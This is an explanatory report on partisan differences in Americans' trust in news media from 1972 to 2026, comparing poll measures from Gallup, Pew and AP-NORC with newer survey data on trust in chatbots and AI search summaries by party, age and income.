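# Partisan trust in US news and what it suggests about trust in AI-generated information

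## What surveys of trust measure

Trust in the US news media depends heavily on political party, and for decades Democrats have trusted newspapers and broadcasters more than Republicans have. Americans now also get information from chatbots, programs such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok that use a large language model to answer questions in conversation. They also see other AI-generated text, images, audio and video, including news summaries and search answers. In the summer of 2026, 22% of adults reported getting information about the government from a chatbot at least once a week, according to AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026). (AP-NORC is a polling center that the Associated Press news agency runs with NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago.) Will trust in AI-generated information also divide by party?

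Trust in AI could relate to party in four ways. It could divide as trust in news does, with Democrats more trusting. It could divide in the opposite direction, perhaps because Republicans who have given up on newspapers and television turn to chatbots instead. It could show brand sorting, in which supporters of each party trust and use different chatbots, much as some viewers choose Fox News and others CNN. Or party could make little difference, and trust could depend on other factors, such as age or experience with chatbots.

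A poll's questions determine which of these it can detect. Suppose most Democrats trusted one chatbot and most Republicans trusted a rival. A pollster who asked only about "chatbots" might find equal trust in both parties and conclude that party did not matter.

### The news questions

Gallup, Pew and AP-NORC ask Americans different questions about trust in news. Gallup (2023) asks by telephone how much "trust and confidence" people have in the mass media "when it comes to reporting the news fully, accurately ...", giving newspapers, TV and radio as examples. People can answer a great deal, a fair amount, not very much or none at all. Gallup reports the combined share who give the first two answers as trust in the media. *Republicans' trust in media makes sharp comeback* (Fischer, 2026) reports that this share was 33% in September 2026.

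The Pew Research Center (2025) surveys a standing panel of adults, mostly online. It asks "How much, if at all, do you trust the information you get from" each of several sources, including national news organizations, local news organizations and social media sites. Respondents can answer a lot, some, not too much or not at all, and Pew counts "a lot" and "some" as trust. By this measure, 62% trusted national news organizations in September 2026, according to Pew's *Americans' Trust in Information From News Organizations Has Risen* (2026).

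AP-NORC's trust question varies between polls. Its *Assessing the News Media* (2023) used most of Gallup's wording but replaced "mass media" with "news media" and put "a moderate amount" in the middle of the scale. Only 16% chose an answer above "a moderate amount". In its 2026 poll, AP-NORC asked how much people trust information about the government from each of 15 sources, "regardless of how often" they use them, on a scale from a great deal to not at all. It also asked separately how often media reporting is based on factual information.

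| Poll | What people rate | Answers that count as trust | All adults | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, September 2026, from Fischer | Mass media, for full, accurate and fair reporting | A great deal, a fair amount | 33% | 50% | 22% |
| Pew Research Center, September 2026 | Information from national news organizations | A lot, some | 62% | 73% | 50% |
| AP-NORC, spring 2023 | News media, for full, accurate and fair reporting | A great deal, a lot | 16% | 27% | 8% |

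### Why Pew's figures run above Gallup's

Pew's 62% and Gallup's 33% come from the same month, and both can be right. The full answers from a year earlier, September 2025, show the difference more clearly. Pew conducted that survey entirely within the two weeks of Gallup's. In the table below, the Gallup figures come from Mediaite's *Trust in Media Sinks to All-Time Low* (2025) and the Pew figures come from Pew Research Center.

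| Answer (Gallup / Pew) | Gallup | Pew |
|---|---|---|
| A great deal / a lot | 8% | 9% |
| A fair amount / some | 20% | 47% |
| Not very much / not too much | 36% | 33% |
| None at all / not at all | 34% | 12% |

The top answers are almost the same. Most of the extra trust in Pew's figure comes from people who said "some". Someone who believes about half of what they read can comfortably choose "some" but might hesitate over "a fair amount". The labels cannot be the whole explanation, because "none at all" and "not at all" mean the same thing, yet Gallup's share for that answer was nearly three times Pew's.

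The standard in the question probably matters too. Gallup asks about full, accurate and fair reporting. A person who thinks the networks get their facts right but leave out important parts of a story has a reason to give Gallup a low answer, but can still tell Pew that they trust the information. Complaints about political bias are mostly about fairness and omission, so Gallup's wording is more likely to pick them up. Pew's phrase "you get" may also lead people to think of the outlets they follow.

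Another possible explanation for the low trust Gallup finds is its use of the phrase "mass media". In 1972, when Gallup first asked, the phrase would have brought to mind three television networks and a handful of magazines and news agencies. iMediaEthics' *Low trust in the Media?* argued in 2016 that it has since become a vague and negative label, though its author admitted having no corroborating evidence. *Measuring Trust in the Press in a Changing Media Environment* (Daniller, Allen and colleagues, 2017) also considered what people have in mind when they rate the press. But a 2017 experiment suggests that the word "media" does little by itself to lower reported trust. When researchers asked about information from "the news media" on a scale like Pew's, 17% had a lot of trust and 59% had some, according to the American Press Institute's *Previous conceptions of trust in media*. The total,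 76%, is far above anything Gallup was finding. The researchers did not test the phrase "mass media", so the word "mass" may still lower reported trust somewhat.

AP-NORC's 2023 poll partly tests the effect of the answer scale, because it used Gallup's standard of full, accurate and fair reporting but offered a middle answer. In that poll, 45% had little or no trust, while 68% chose one of the bottom two answers in Gallup's poll the same year. Many people who have to pick a side on Gallup's scale seem to take a middle answer when there is one. AP-NORC also interviewed mostly online, and some people may answer differently online than to a telephone interviewer. Several things changed at once in all these comparisons, so they do not show how much each one contributes, but they do show that it would be a mistake to compare one pollster's figure for chatbots with another's figure for news.

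### The party gap and leaners

The party gap is the percentage of Democrats who trust a source minus the percentage of Republicans who do. A negative gap means a larger share of Republicans trust it. In the latest readings in the first table, the gap is 28 points for Gallup and 23 for Pew. In AP-NORC's 2023 poll, it is 19 points.

These figures depend on where the pollster draws the line between trust and distrust. In AP-NORC's poll, 47% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans chose "a moderate amount". Counting that answer as trust raises the totals to 74% and 40% and widens the party gap from 19 points to 34.

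The partisan gap also varies with what people are rating. In the Pew Research Center's September 2026 survey, it was 12 points for local news organizations and only 3 for social media sites. In December 2025, 61% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans told Pew they had confidence in journalists, a gap of 36 points. Three months earlier, the gap for national news organizations had been 25 points.

Surveys also differ in whom they count as Democrats and Republicans. Many Americans call themselves independents but say, when pressed, that they feel closer to one party. Pollsters call them leaners. Pew counts leaners with the party they lean toward, while Gallup's media series reports independents separately. In Gallup's 2023 poll, independents were the largest group, at 466 of 1,016 people after weighting. In the 2026 AP-NORC poll, 10% of adults leaned Democratic, 11% leaned Republican and 26% leaned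 neither way.

Suppose, for example, that 60% of declared Democrats and 20% of declared Republicans trust a source, a gap of 40 points. Leaners are less divided, at 40% on the Democratic side and 30% on the Republican side. Adding them in the proportions AP-NORC found lowers the Democratic figure to 55% and raises the Republican figure to 23%, which narrows the gap to 32 points. If leaners trusted the source at the same rate as their party's declared members, adding them would not change the gap. Part of the difference between Gallup's gap and Pew's may therefore come from how they sort people.

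Sample size limits how precisely a single year's poll can measure the gap between parties. Gallup's 2023 poll included 313 Republicans and 253 Democrats, so a party gap in its results has a margin of error of roughly ten points either way. Pew's 2025 survey included more than 2,300 people in each party group, counting those who only lean toward a party, and its gap had a margin of error of about three points.

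### Four things "trust in AI" can mean

Polls about AI often do not distinguish between trust in a chatbot's answers, trust in the companies that make chatbots, feelings about AI as a technology, and confidence in the government to regulate it.

Trust in a chatbot's answers is the closest match to trust in news, since both are about whether to believe a piece of information. Question wording makes a large difference here too. In AP-NORC's 2026 poll, 7% of adults had a great deal or quite a bit of trust in chatbots for information about the government, compared with 22% for national television networks. But 16% thought the results of AI chat programs were always or often based on factual information, close to the 18% who thought so of reporting from the media. One possible reason for the difference is that the first question was about government, where people may want a source with reporters,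 while the second didn't specify a subject.

People's feelings about AI reflect much more than whether they trust its information. Someone can fear for jobs or dislike data centers and still believe what a chatbot tells them about a tax form. In the same poll, 47% were more concerned than excited about AI's future effect on how they get information, and 11% were more excited. Asked about the next ten years, 52% expected AI to do society more harm than good, but only 26% said the same about its effect on them personally. Thirty-five percent of adults found it easy to get reliable information from AI in daily life.

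Trust in AI companies is a judgment of how firms like OpenAI or Google behave, such as whether they protect personal data or admit to faults in their products. People can think badly of a company and still use its products. Confidence in the government to regulate AI is partly an opinion of the government, so it could rise or fall when the presidency changes hands, even if opinions of chatbots stay the same. Low confidence is also hard to interpret, because a person may expect officials to do either too little or too much.

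The party gap may not run in the same direction on all four. Republicans could be more hopeful about the technology than Democrats but no more inclined to believe its answers. A headline that one party "trusts AI more" therefore means little unless readers know what the pollster asked. Questions about AI's answers should carry the most weight in a comparison with trust in news.

### What people say and what they rely on

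A Republican who tells Gallup that he has no trust at all in the mass media may have judged its reporting false, or he may be taking his party's side. A Democrat who reports great trust may also be siding with his party. Political scientists call this kind of partisan answer "expressive responding", and they cannot tell it from sincere belief using a single survey answer. Where the parties have no settled position on chatbots, people have no party line to express, so a small party gap in an early poll could widen quickly once politicians took opposing positions.

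Trust answers also don't reliably predict use. In AP-NORC's 2023 poll, 39% of people who often or sometimes got news from national outlets had little or no trust in the news media. When Republicans named the sources they relied on in the American Press Institute's *Support for the watchdog*, CNN was the second most common answer, at 18%. AP-NORC's *“My” Media Versus “The” Media* notes that Americans consumed more news over a decade in which they said they trusted it less.

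People who distrust "the media" often trust particular outlets. The Pew Research Center compared adults who had at least some trust in information from national news organizations with those who had little or none. The distrustful group was more likely to trust Fox News, Newsmax and *The Joe Rogan Experience*, a podcast. A general question about the media doesn't show which outlets these people trust, but polls that ask about each outlet do. YouGov's *Trust in Media 2026* (2026) covers 48 news outlets and 17 online sources. To find out whether different groups trust different AI products, pollsters would have to ask about ChatGPT, Grok and their rivals by name.

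Many people already use chatbots without trusting them much. In the 2026 AP-NORC poll, 22% of adults got information about the government from a chatbot at least weekly, but only 7% of all adults had a high level of trust in what chatbots told them on that subject. Even if everyone in that 7% was a weekly user, about two-thirds of weekly users did not have a high level of trust in the information.

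## Party differences in trust in US news, 1972 to 2026

Gallup has the longest record of Americans' trust in the news media. It began asking in 1972, and in its three polls from that decade, between 68% and 72% of adults had a great deal or a fair amount of trust. In 1972, 6% had none at all, according to Gallup's *Five Key Insights Into Americans' Views of the News Media*. By Gallup's next poll, in 1997, trust had fallen to 53%. Because of the gap of about 20 years, these polls don't show when trust fell or how quickly.

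### The gap before 2016

From 1997 to 2003, slightly more than half of Americans trusted the media in each Gallup poll. Trust fell to 44% in 2004 and recovered to 50% in 2005. It has not been above 47% since, according to Gallup's *Media Confidence in U.S. Matches 2016 Record Low* and later polls.

The parties were closer in their trust in news early in this period. In Fischer's chart of Gallup's figures by party, which starts in 1997, Republican trust falls from 52%. Gallup's *Americans' Trust In Media Remains Near Record Low* reports a party gap of at least ten points in every poll since 2001, which suggests that the gap was sometimes smaller before then.

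Republican trust averaged 36% during George W. Bush's presidency and just under 30% during Barack Obama's, according to AllSides' *Trump era drives largest-ever party divide in media trust* (2020). By 2020 it was 10%. About half of the Republican decline from 52% to 10% therefore came before the 2016 election year, so Donald Trump's campaign and what followed can explain only the other half.

### 2016 and the record gap

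Overall trust dropped to 32% in September 2016, during an election campaign in which Trump attacked the press, and it fell in both parties. Democratic trust sank to 51%, its lowest level up to then, but soon recovered and ranged from 68% to 76% between 2017 and 2022, peaking in 2018, according to Gallup's *Americans' Trust in Media Remains at Trend Low* and Fischer. Republican trust did not recover and stayed at or below 21% in every poll from 2016 to 2025.

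The gap was between 54 and 63 points in each year from 2017 to 2022, the widest Gallup has recorded. The recovery in Democratic trust accounts for a good part of that. In 2021, for example, Gallup reported that Democratic trust was eight points below its 2018 peak and Republican trust was one point above its 2020 low. Those levels were 68% and 11%, a gap of 57 points. The gap would have been 40 points if Democratic trust had still been at its 2016 level.

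The national average hid most of the difference between the parties. In 2018, 45% of all adults trusted the media, 13 points more than in 2016, but no more than 21% of Republicans did.

Many Republicans also moved from mild distrust to complete distrust. The share with no trust at all rose from 27% in 2015 to 48% in 2017. It passed 50% in 2020 and reached 62% in 2025, according to Axios' *Media trust hits new low across the political spectrum* (2025). Far fewer Democrats have had strong trust in the media. As of 2022, the share with "a great deal" of trust had never exceeded 26%, and that year it was 18%. In 2024, the parties differed by 42 points in the share who trusted the media and by 53 points in the share with no trust at all (59% of Republicans and 6% of Democrats).

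### How the gap halved between 2022 and 2026

The table gives Gallup's results for each September. The 2025 row comes from Gallup's *Trust in Media at New Low of 28% in U.S.* and the 2026 row from Fischer.

| Year | All adults | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 34% | 70% | 27% | 14% | 56 points |
| 2023 | 32% | 58% | 29% | 11% | 47 points |
| 2024 | 31% | 54% | 27% | 12% | 42 points |
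| 2025 | 28% | 51% | 27% | 8% | 43 points |
| 2026 | 33% | 50% | 31% | 22% | 28 points |

Between 2022 and 2025, the gap narrowed because Democratic trust fell 19 points while Republican trust fell 6. Republican trust then rose 14 points in a single year, while Democratic trust hardly changed. Over the four years, the Democratic decline accounts for 20 points of the 28-point narrowing and the Republican increase for 8.

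In 2026, 22% of Republicans trusted the media, the highest share since 2015. It was also the first year without a majority of Democrats trusting the media.

Gallup published the 2026 results on September 29. In *U.S. Media Trust*, Saad (2026) attributed the small rise in overall trust mainly to Republicans, and a simple calculation supports this. Gallup's *New High of 45% in U.S. Identify as Political Independents* reported that 27% of adults identified as Republicans, 27% as Democrats and 45% as independents in 2025. If those shares held in 2026, the rise among Republicans added 3.8 points to the national figure, the smaller rise among independents added 1.8, and the decline among Democrats subtracted 0.3. The total of 5.3 points is close to the actual increase of 5. Gallup finished interviewing on September 17, before the White House banned several news outlets, so the poll could not capture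 any reaction to the ban.

In Gallup's polls by party since 1997, Democrats have always trusted the media more than Republicans have, under presidents of both parties, though the size of the gap has changed many times. Confidence in the presidency, by contrast, depends on who holds the office. In June 2026, with Trump in the White House, 74% of Republicans and 4% of Democrats had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in the presidency, according to Gallup's *June Wave 1* (2026).

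### Could the 2026 change be chance?

A Gallup poll of about 1,000 adults includes around 300 people from each party, so some of the year-to-year movement is due to chance in who answers the phone. The fall in the gap from 43 points to 28 depends on four percentages, each with its own sampling error. For a simple random sample, the variance of a percentage is p(1 − p)/n, where p is the share who trust the media and n is the number of people asked. If the samples are independent, the variance of the change in the gap is the sum of the four variances.

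| Group | p | p(1 − p)/300 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats, 2025 | 0.51 | 0.00083 |
| Republicans, 2025 | 0.08 | 0.00025 |
| Democrats, 2026 | 0.50 | 0.00083 |
| Republicans, 2026 | 0.22 | 0.00057 |
| Total | | 0.00248 |

The square root of 0.00248 is about 0.05. Multiplying by 1.96, the usual factor for 95% confidence, gives a margin of about 10 percentage points either way.

The real margin is larger because pollsters weight their results, counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches the population. This makes the estimates less precise. A simple random sample of 1,001 people would have a margin of 3.1 points on a result near 50%, but Gallup reports 4 points for a sample of that size after allowing for weighting. Increasing the 10-point margin by the same ratio gives about 13 points.

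The gap probably narrowed between 2025 and 2026, but the true change could be anywhere from about 2 to 28 points. The increase in Republican trust is more certain, at 14 points with a margin of error of about 7. Some smaller movements in the table mean little, including the Republican dip from 12% to 8% in 2025 and the one-point widening of the gap that year. If the 8% was a little too low by chance, the 2026 rebound looks larger than it was.

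Changes in who called themselves Republicans are unlikely to explain most of the rise. If many distrustful Republicans had become independents, trust among the remaining Republicans would have gone up without anybody changing their mind. But Republicans who trusted the media made up about 2% of all adults in 2025 (8% of the 27% who were Republicans). For that same group to make up 22% of the party, departures would have had to shrink the party from 27% of adults to about 10%.

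### Pew's figures since 2016

The Pew Research Center, whose samples are several times larger than Gallup's, has asked about trust in three kinds of source since 2016, though its wording has changed. The table shows the percentages of people who have "a lot of" or "some" trust in information from national news organizations, followed by the party gap for each kind of source.

| Survey | Democrats, national news | Republicans, national news | Gap, national news | Gap, local news | Gap, social media |
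|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2016 | 83% | 70% | 13 | 6 | 4 |
| March 2017 | 84% | 56% | 28 | 3 | 4 |
| March 2018 | 83% | 57% | 26 | 7 | 7 |
| July 2019 | 86% | 64% | 22 | 6 | 8 |
| November 2019 | 81% | 49% | 32 | 10 | 8 |
| June 2021 | 78% | 35% | 43 | 18 | 15 |
| August 2022 | 77% | 42% | 35 | 16 | 11 |
| September 2024 | 78% | 40% | 38 | 17 | 1 |
| March 2025 | 81% | 53% | 28 | 12 | −7 |
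| September 2025 | 69% | 44% | 25 | 14 | 0 |
| September 2026 | 73% | 50% | 23 | 12 | 3 |

In February 2016, seven in ten Republicans had at least some trust in national news. By June 2021 that share had halved, while the Democratic share had fallen by only five points. The gap between the parties in Pew's surveys grew from 13 points to 43 entirely because of the Republican decline, since the Democratic decline alone would have narrowed it.

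The trend between those dates is uneven, partly perhaps because of the survey itself. Republican trust in national news fell 15 points between July and November 2019. But trust in social media sites among all adults fell 13 points over the same months, and trust in local news fell 6. A single event seems unlikely to have damaged all three at once, so a change in the questionnaire may have contributed.

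Gallup and Pew found similar changes between September 2024 and September 2026. The gap between the parties narrowed by 14 points in Gallup's polls and 15 in Pew's. In both, Republican trust rose by 10 points and Democratic trust fell by 4 or 5. They differ on the timing. Pew found that Republican trust rose steadily, from 40% to 44% to 50%, while Gallup found that it dipped and then jumped. Pew's gap narrowed by only 2 points in the final year, which is within its margin of error. The gradual rise Pew found is more believable because Pew's sample was larger.

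The two pollsters also disagree about Democrats between 2022 and 2024. Gallup found Democratic trust falling from 70% to 54%, while Pew found 77% in August 2022 and 78% in September 2024. Gallup's 16-point drop is too large to be sampling error. Pew also found no such drop in Democrats' confidence in journalists to act in the public's best interests. The share with at least a fair amount of confidence was 64% in September 2022, 61% in October 2023 and 66% in October 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *Majority of Americans express low confidence in journalists*.

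Gallup's emphasis on fairness could explain this, if Democrats grew less satisfied with the coverage but still believed most of the information. Or declared Democrats may have lost trust while people who only lean Democratic, whom Pew includes, did not. Either way, the evidence that Democrats lost trust in the media before 2025 comes mainly from one question.

By September 2025, Pew also found a clear decline in Democrats' trust in news. It had fallen from 81% to 69% in six months, and had regained only a third of that loss by the 2026 survey.

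On the question about journalists, the partisan gap was 54 points in November 2020 and has ranged from 35 to 43 points since September 2022. Republican confidence has never been above 27%. Gallup and Pew found a Republican recovery in 2026, but YouGov (2026), which asked about individual outlets, found that Republicans' average net trust fell from −1 to −6. Net trust is the share who call an outlet trustworthy minus the share who call it untrustworthy.

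In Pew's 2026 survey, 57% of moderate and liberal Republicans had at least some trust in national news, compared with 46% of conservative Republicans. Democrats had no comparable split.

### Strong trust is rare in both parties

AP-NORC asked different questions in 2023 and 2026, so its results do not form a single series. In the 2023 poll, the share of people with high trust differed by 19 points between the parties, and 60% of Republicans and 26% of Democrats had little or no trust. Sixty-one percent of Republicans and 23% of Democrats thought the news media did more to hurt democracy than to protect it.

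In 2026, 30% of Democrats and 11% of Republicans told AP-NORC that media reporting is always or often based on facts. The gap was again 19 points, but the questions were different, so the match does not show that the gap stayed the same. Independents were close to Republicans both times, at 11%.

Few Democrats chose the most trusting answers in either poll. In 2026, 52% of Democrats said reporting was "sometimes" factual, and 18% said it was "rarely" or "never" factual, compared with 45% of Republicans who chose "rarely" or "never".

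Gallup's separate question about confidence in institutions also shows a wider party gap in low confidence than in high confidence. In June 2026, 23% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in newspapers, as did 17% and 7% in television news. But most Republicans (57%) had "very little" confidence in newspapers, compared with 24% of Democrats, whose most common answer was "some".

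### Local news and social media

Most people in both parties have continued to trust local news. Republican trust in it never fell below 63% in Pew's surveys. But the party gap over local news also grew, from 3 points in March 2017 to 18 points in June 2021, in the same survey in which the gap over national news peaked. Republicans may have been extending their opinion of the national press to local stations and papers, or they may have had complaints about local coverage too. Pew's figures alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

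Social media sites are the least trusted of the three, but trust in them differs little by party. In September 2026, 40% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans had at least some trust in information from them. This is the clearest evidence in these surveys that trust can be low without a large gap between the parties.

In June 2021, 19% of Republicans trusted social media, 15 points fewer than Democrats. By March 2025 the Republican figure had risen to 45%, 7 points above the Democratic one. Six months later the parties were level. The party gap in trust in a source can therefore disappear and even reverse within four years, though this has not happened with national news in any of Pew's surveys.

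International polling gives little direct evidence on whether distrust of news has to follow party. Gallup compares opinion of the media across countries, but on how free people think the media are rather than how much they trust them. *U.S. Media Freedom* (Vigers, 2026) reports that 69% of people in the US say the media have a lot of freedom, a record low, and that the country is below the average for the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy nations, for the first time. Someone may believe that journalists are free to publish what they like and still think they choose to mislead.

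### Age differences within each party

The party gap is much wider among older Americans than among younger ones. The table compares Gallup's combined polls from 2023 to 2025 with Pew's survey of September 2026. Gallup's figures for Republicans by age come from MediaPost.

| Age | Democrats, Gallup | Republicans, Gallup | Gap, Gallup | Democrats, Pew | Republicans, Pew | Gap, Pew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
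| 18–29 | 38% | 12% | 26 | 65% | 54% | 11 |
| 30–49 | 42% | 6% | 36 | 69% | 46% | 23 |
| 50–64 | 59% | 8% | 51 | 77% | 50% | 27 |
| 65 and older | 69% | 17% | 52 | 86% | 54% | 32 |

Most of this pattern comes from Democrats. Their trust rises steadily with age in both surveys, while Republicans' trust varies little with age. A Democrat and a Republican over 65 are therefore likely to disagree about the news, while a Democrat and a Republican in their twenties are less likely to.

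In the early 2000s, all four age groups in Gallup's polls had similar levels of trust in the news, just above 50%. Trust has since declined in every group, but least among people 65 and older. Aging alone probably doesn't explain this gap, because it should have made older people more trusting 20 years ago as well. Differences in the media each generation grew up with could be part of the reason, as could changes in each generation's politics.

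If younger Democrats keep their present level of trust as they age, the party gap will tend to shrink as they replace older Democrats, even if no one becomes more trusting. Rising trust among young Republicans could shrink it faster. In Pew's surveys, trust in national news among Republicans under 30 rose from 42% in 2025 to 54% in 2026.

Figures for young people in one party are especially uncertain because they come from small groups. In Gallup's combined polls for 2022 to 2024, 31% of Democrats under 30 trusted the media. When Gallup dropped 2022 and added 2025, the figure rose to 38%. If each year counted equally, a rise that large would require trust among young Democrats to be about 21 points higher in 2025 than in 2022, but trust among all Democrats fell 19 points over the same period. Much of the increase is more likely to be due to chance than to a real change in trust.

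Education matters less than age among Democrats and Republicans. Combining its polls from 2020 to 2022, Gallup found no difference in media trust between people with and without a college degree within either party. Among independents, graduates trusted the media more.

Trust in information from social media varies far more by age than by party. Younger adults trust it more than older adults do, the reverse of the age pattern for news. In Pew's 2026 survey, 55% of Democrats under 30 had at least some trust in information from these sites, compared with 26% of Democrats aged 65 and older. Among Republicans, the figures were 47% and 24%. The parties were no more than 8 points apart in any age group.

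## Party differences in trust in chatbots and AI-generated content

Few Americans have much trust in chatbots, but the number is growing. In AP-NORC's 2026 poll of 1,036 adults, conducted from July 29 to August 10, chatbots were the least trusted of 15 sources of information about the government. The share of people with high trust was 7% for chatbots, 9% for businesses, 12% for social media and 27% for public TV and radio, the highest share for any source.

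AP-NORC asked many of the same questions in the summer of 2024.

| Question | Answer | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in chatbots for information about the government | A great deal, quite a bit | 3% | 7% |
| | Not at all | 61% | 41% |
| How often chatbot results are based on facts | Always, often | 8% | 16% |
| | Rarely, never | 51% | 41% |
| How often results from AI-assisted search engines are based on facts | Always, often | 12% | 16% |
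| | Rarely, never | 45% | 36% |
| Confidence that information from AI is reliable and factual | Extremely, very | 5% | 9% |
| | Somewhat | 30% | 41% |
| | Not very, not at all | 64% | 49% |

The largest change was in the share with no trust at all in chatbots, which fell by 20 points, while the share with a high level of trust rose by only 4. Many people seem to have moved from no trust to a little or moderate trust. A change in question wording may explain part of the rise in the share who think chatbot results are usually factual, because AP-NORC gave ChatGPT and Claude as examples in 2026 but gave no examples in 2024.

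Pew has found much higher trust in AI search summaries, the short answers that search engines such as Google show separately from the usual list of links. In August 2025, 53% of adults who had seen these summaries had at least some trust in them, but only 6% trusted them a lot, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results*. A year later, the share with at least some trust was 58%, according to Plainspoke (2026), a newsletter that summarized Pew's survey of 5,166 adults.

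The 7% and Pew's 58% are compatible because Pew's figure includes people with only "some" trust and leaves out anyone who had not seen the summaries. AP-NORC's question about confidence is closer to Pew's, and 50% said they were at least somewhat confident. Roughly half of Americans therefore find AI answers fairly believable, but fewer than one in ten trust them strongly.

### Trust by party

The best evidence on party differences comes from Pew's August 2025 survey of 5,153 adults. Among those who had seen AI summaries, 54% of Republicans and 53% of Democrats had at least some trust in them. The margin of error on a gap like this is three or four points, so any real difference in trust was small. Republicans and Democrats also agreed on how useful the summaries were.

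When Pew asked the same panel about national news organizations a month later, the party gap was 25 points. The two questions are similar enough to compare, although people who had never noticed an AI summary did not rate the summaries and might have trusted them less.

The results also suggest that the parties differ in how they rank AI against national news. Republicans were 10 points more likely to trust AI summaries than national news, while Democrats were 16 points less likely. A Republican and a Democrat can therefore trust an AI answer equally and still disagree about whether it is better than a newspaper.

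AP-NORC published opinions of the media by party, but opinions of chatbots only for adults overall, 16% of whom thought chatbot results were usually factual. If both parties are close to that figure, Republicans rate chatbots slightly higher than the media (about 16% versus 11%) and Democrats rate them much lower (about 16% versus 30%), which would match Pew's pattern.

Even a party breakdown of AP-NORC's 7% figure for high trust in chatbots would be of little use for comparing the parties, because so few people had high trust. Democrats and Republicans, including leaners, each made up 37% of the people in the poll. If everyone with high trust had been a Democrat, 19% of Democrats would have had it, so the gap could not have been more than 19 points. The parties could differ more in the share with no trust at all, which was 41% overall. Pew's question also leaves room for a larger gap, because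 about half of people chose each side.

A poll of voters in June 2026 found Republicans slightly more trusting of AI than Democrats. Noble Predictive Insights surveyed 2,585 people from June 1 to 4, asking how much they trusted AI to provide accurate and unbiased information about politics and current events. The Center Square's *Poll* (2026) reports that 39% of Republicans, 34% of Democrats and 28% of independents who leaned toward neither party said they trusted it "a great deal".

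That description is probably wrong, and the 39% and 34% most likely combine the two most trusting answers. The article reports that 57% of voters trusted AI "not very much" or "not at all", which leaves 43% for all other answers. The three groups' average, weighted by size, is about 35%, so if all of those people had chosen "a great deal", only about 8% would be left for the next answer down and for anyone who was unsure. Very few people choose the top answer in other polls. In AP-NORC's poll, 1% of adults trusted chatbots "a great deal".

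On that reading, the party gap is −5 points. With 915 Republicans and 1,013 Democrats, the gap's margin of error is a little over 4 points before accounting for weighting and perhaps 5 or 6 after, so the parties might not differ at all. The question is still useful because it is about whether AI is unbiased, much as Gallup's is about whether the mass media are fair. Comparison with Gallup's 2026 results is rough because the pollsters and samples differ, but Republicans again rate AI above the news media (39% against 22%) and Democrats rate it below (34% against 50%).

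Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) covers a more demanding kind of trust, relying on a chatbot to help choose a candidate. In March 2026, the polling firm asked 1,000 adults how comfortable they would be doing this, and 59% of Republicans, 63% of Democrats and 67% of independents were not comfortable. The four-point difference between Republicans and Democrats is well within the margin of error for a sample of this size. People might also refuse such help on principle, even if they think chatbots are accurate.

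Independents were the most doubtful group in both polls, but in Gallup's recent polls on news, their trust has ranked between that of the two parties. Many independents may distrust all political information. In another poll, in May 2026, 56% of independents thought that neither AI tools nor the candidates themselves gave accurate information about candidates.

Trust in AI differs more by income and age than by party. In Pew's 2025 survey, 63% of upper-income adults who had seen AI summaries had at least some trust in them, compared with 50% of lower-income adults. Older Americans trust AI the least, although they trust news the most. The Center Square found that 64% of voters over 65 had little or no trust in AI for political information, compared with 54% of those under 30.

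### Use for news and politics

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats and Republicans used chatbots at nearly the same rate (50% and 49%), based on a Pew survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026. Democrats were more likely to have heard a lot about chatbots (49%, against 39% of Republicans), but this greater familiarity had not led to more use.

News is a minor but growing use of chatbots. Haner (2026), in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*, found that 15% of adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9% a year earlier. Another 20% did so rarely. Only 1% preferred chatbots to other ways of getting news.

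Estimates of political use vary with the question. In Verasight's poll, 56% had never used chatbots to inform themselves about politics, and the other 44% had most often done so to check something they had seen or heard. But in Pew's mid-October 2026 survey of 5,273 adults, only 8% were using chatbots for information about that year's elections (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). Someone who once asked a chatbot about tariffs would be in the 44% but probably not in the 8%.

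caucusai's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) gives figures by party from a poll of 1,892 registered voters that the firm Change Research conducted in May. Seventeen percent of people planning to vote Republican for Congress and 15% of those planning to vote Democratic were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates. Among undecided voters, 9% were. Sixty percent of Democrats, 54% of Republicans and 68% of independents said they were very unlikely to.

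Many more people read AI answers in search summaries, without opening a chatbot. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 59% of adults saw these summaries often in August 2026, up from 45% in 2025. In AP-NORC's poll, an internet search was the most common first step for checking whether election news was true (37%), while 4% went first to a chatbot. Trust in search summaries may therefore matter more for political information at present than trust in chatbots.

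In 2025, 49% of Democrats and 42% of Republicans often saw AI summaries. Liberal Democrats accounted for the difference.

In August 2025, about half of people who get news from chatbots said they at least sometimes came across news there that they thought was inaccurate. Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* found no major difference by party. The share was 59% among users under 30 and 36% among those 65 and older. By August 2026, the overall share was 57%.

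These answers measure suspected errors, and the true number could be higher or lower. Many users aren't confident that they can tell what is true. In 2026, 29% of people who got news from chatbots found this easy, 36% found it difficult and 34% were not sure, according to Plainspoke. Republicans and Democrats could also report errors equally often while objecting to different things. One person may be thinking of a wrong date, and another of an answer that seemed to favor the other side.

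### How the AI gaps compare with the news gap

The table compares the party gaps for AI, which are negative where Republicans are ahead, with Pew's gap for national news.

| Measure | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least some trust in national news organizations | Pew, September 2025 | 69% | 44% | 25 |
| At least some trust in AI search summaries, among people who have seen them | Pew Research Center, August 2025 | 53% | 54% | −1 |
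| Trust in AI for accurate and unbiased political information | The Center Square, June 2026 | 34% | 39% | −5 |
| Comfortable using a chatbot to help choose a candidate | Verasight, March 2026 | 37% | 41% | −4 |
| Ever use a chatbot | Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026 | 50% | 49% | 1 |
| Likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, by planned vote | caucusai, May 2026 | 15% | 17% | −2 |

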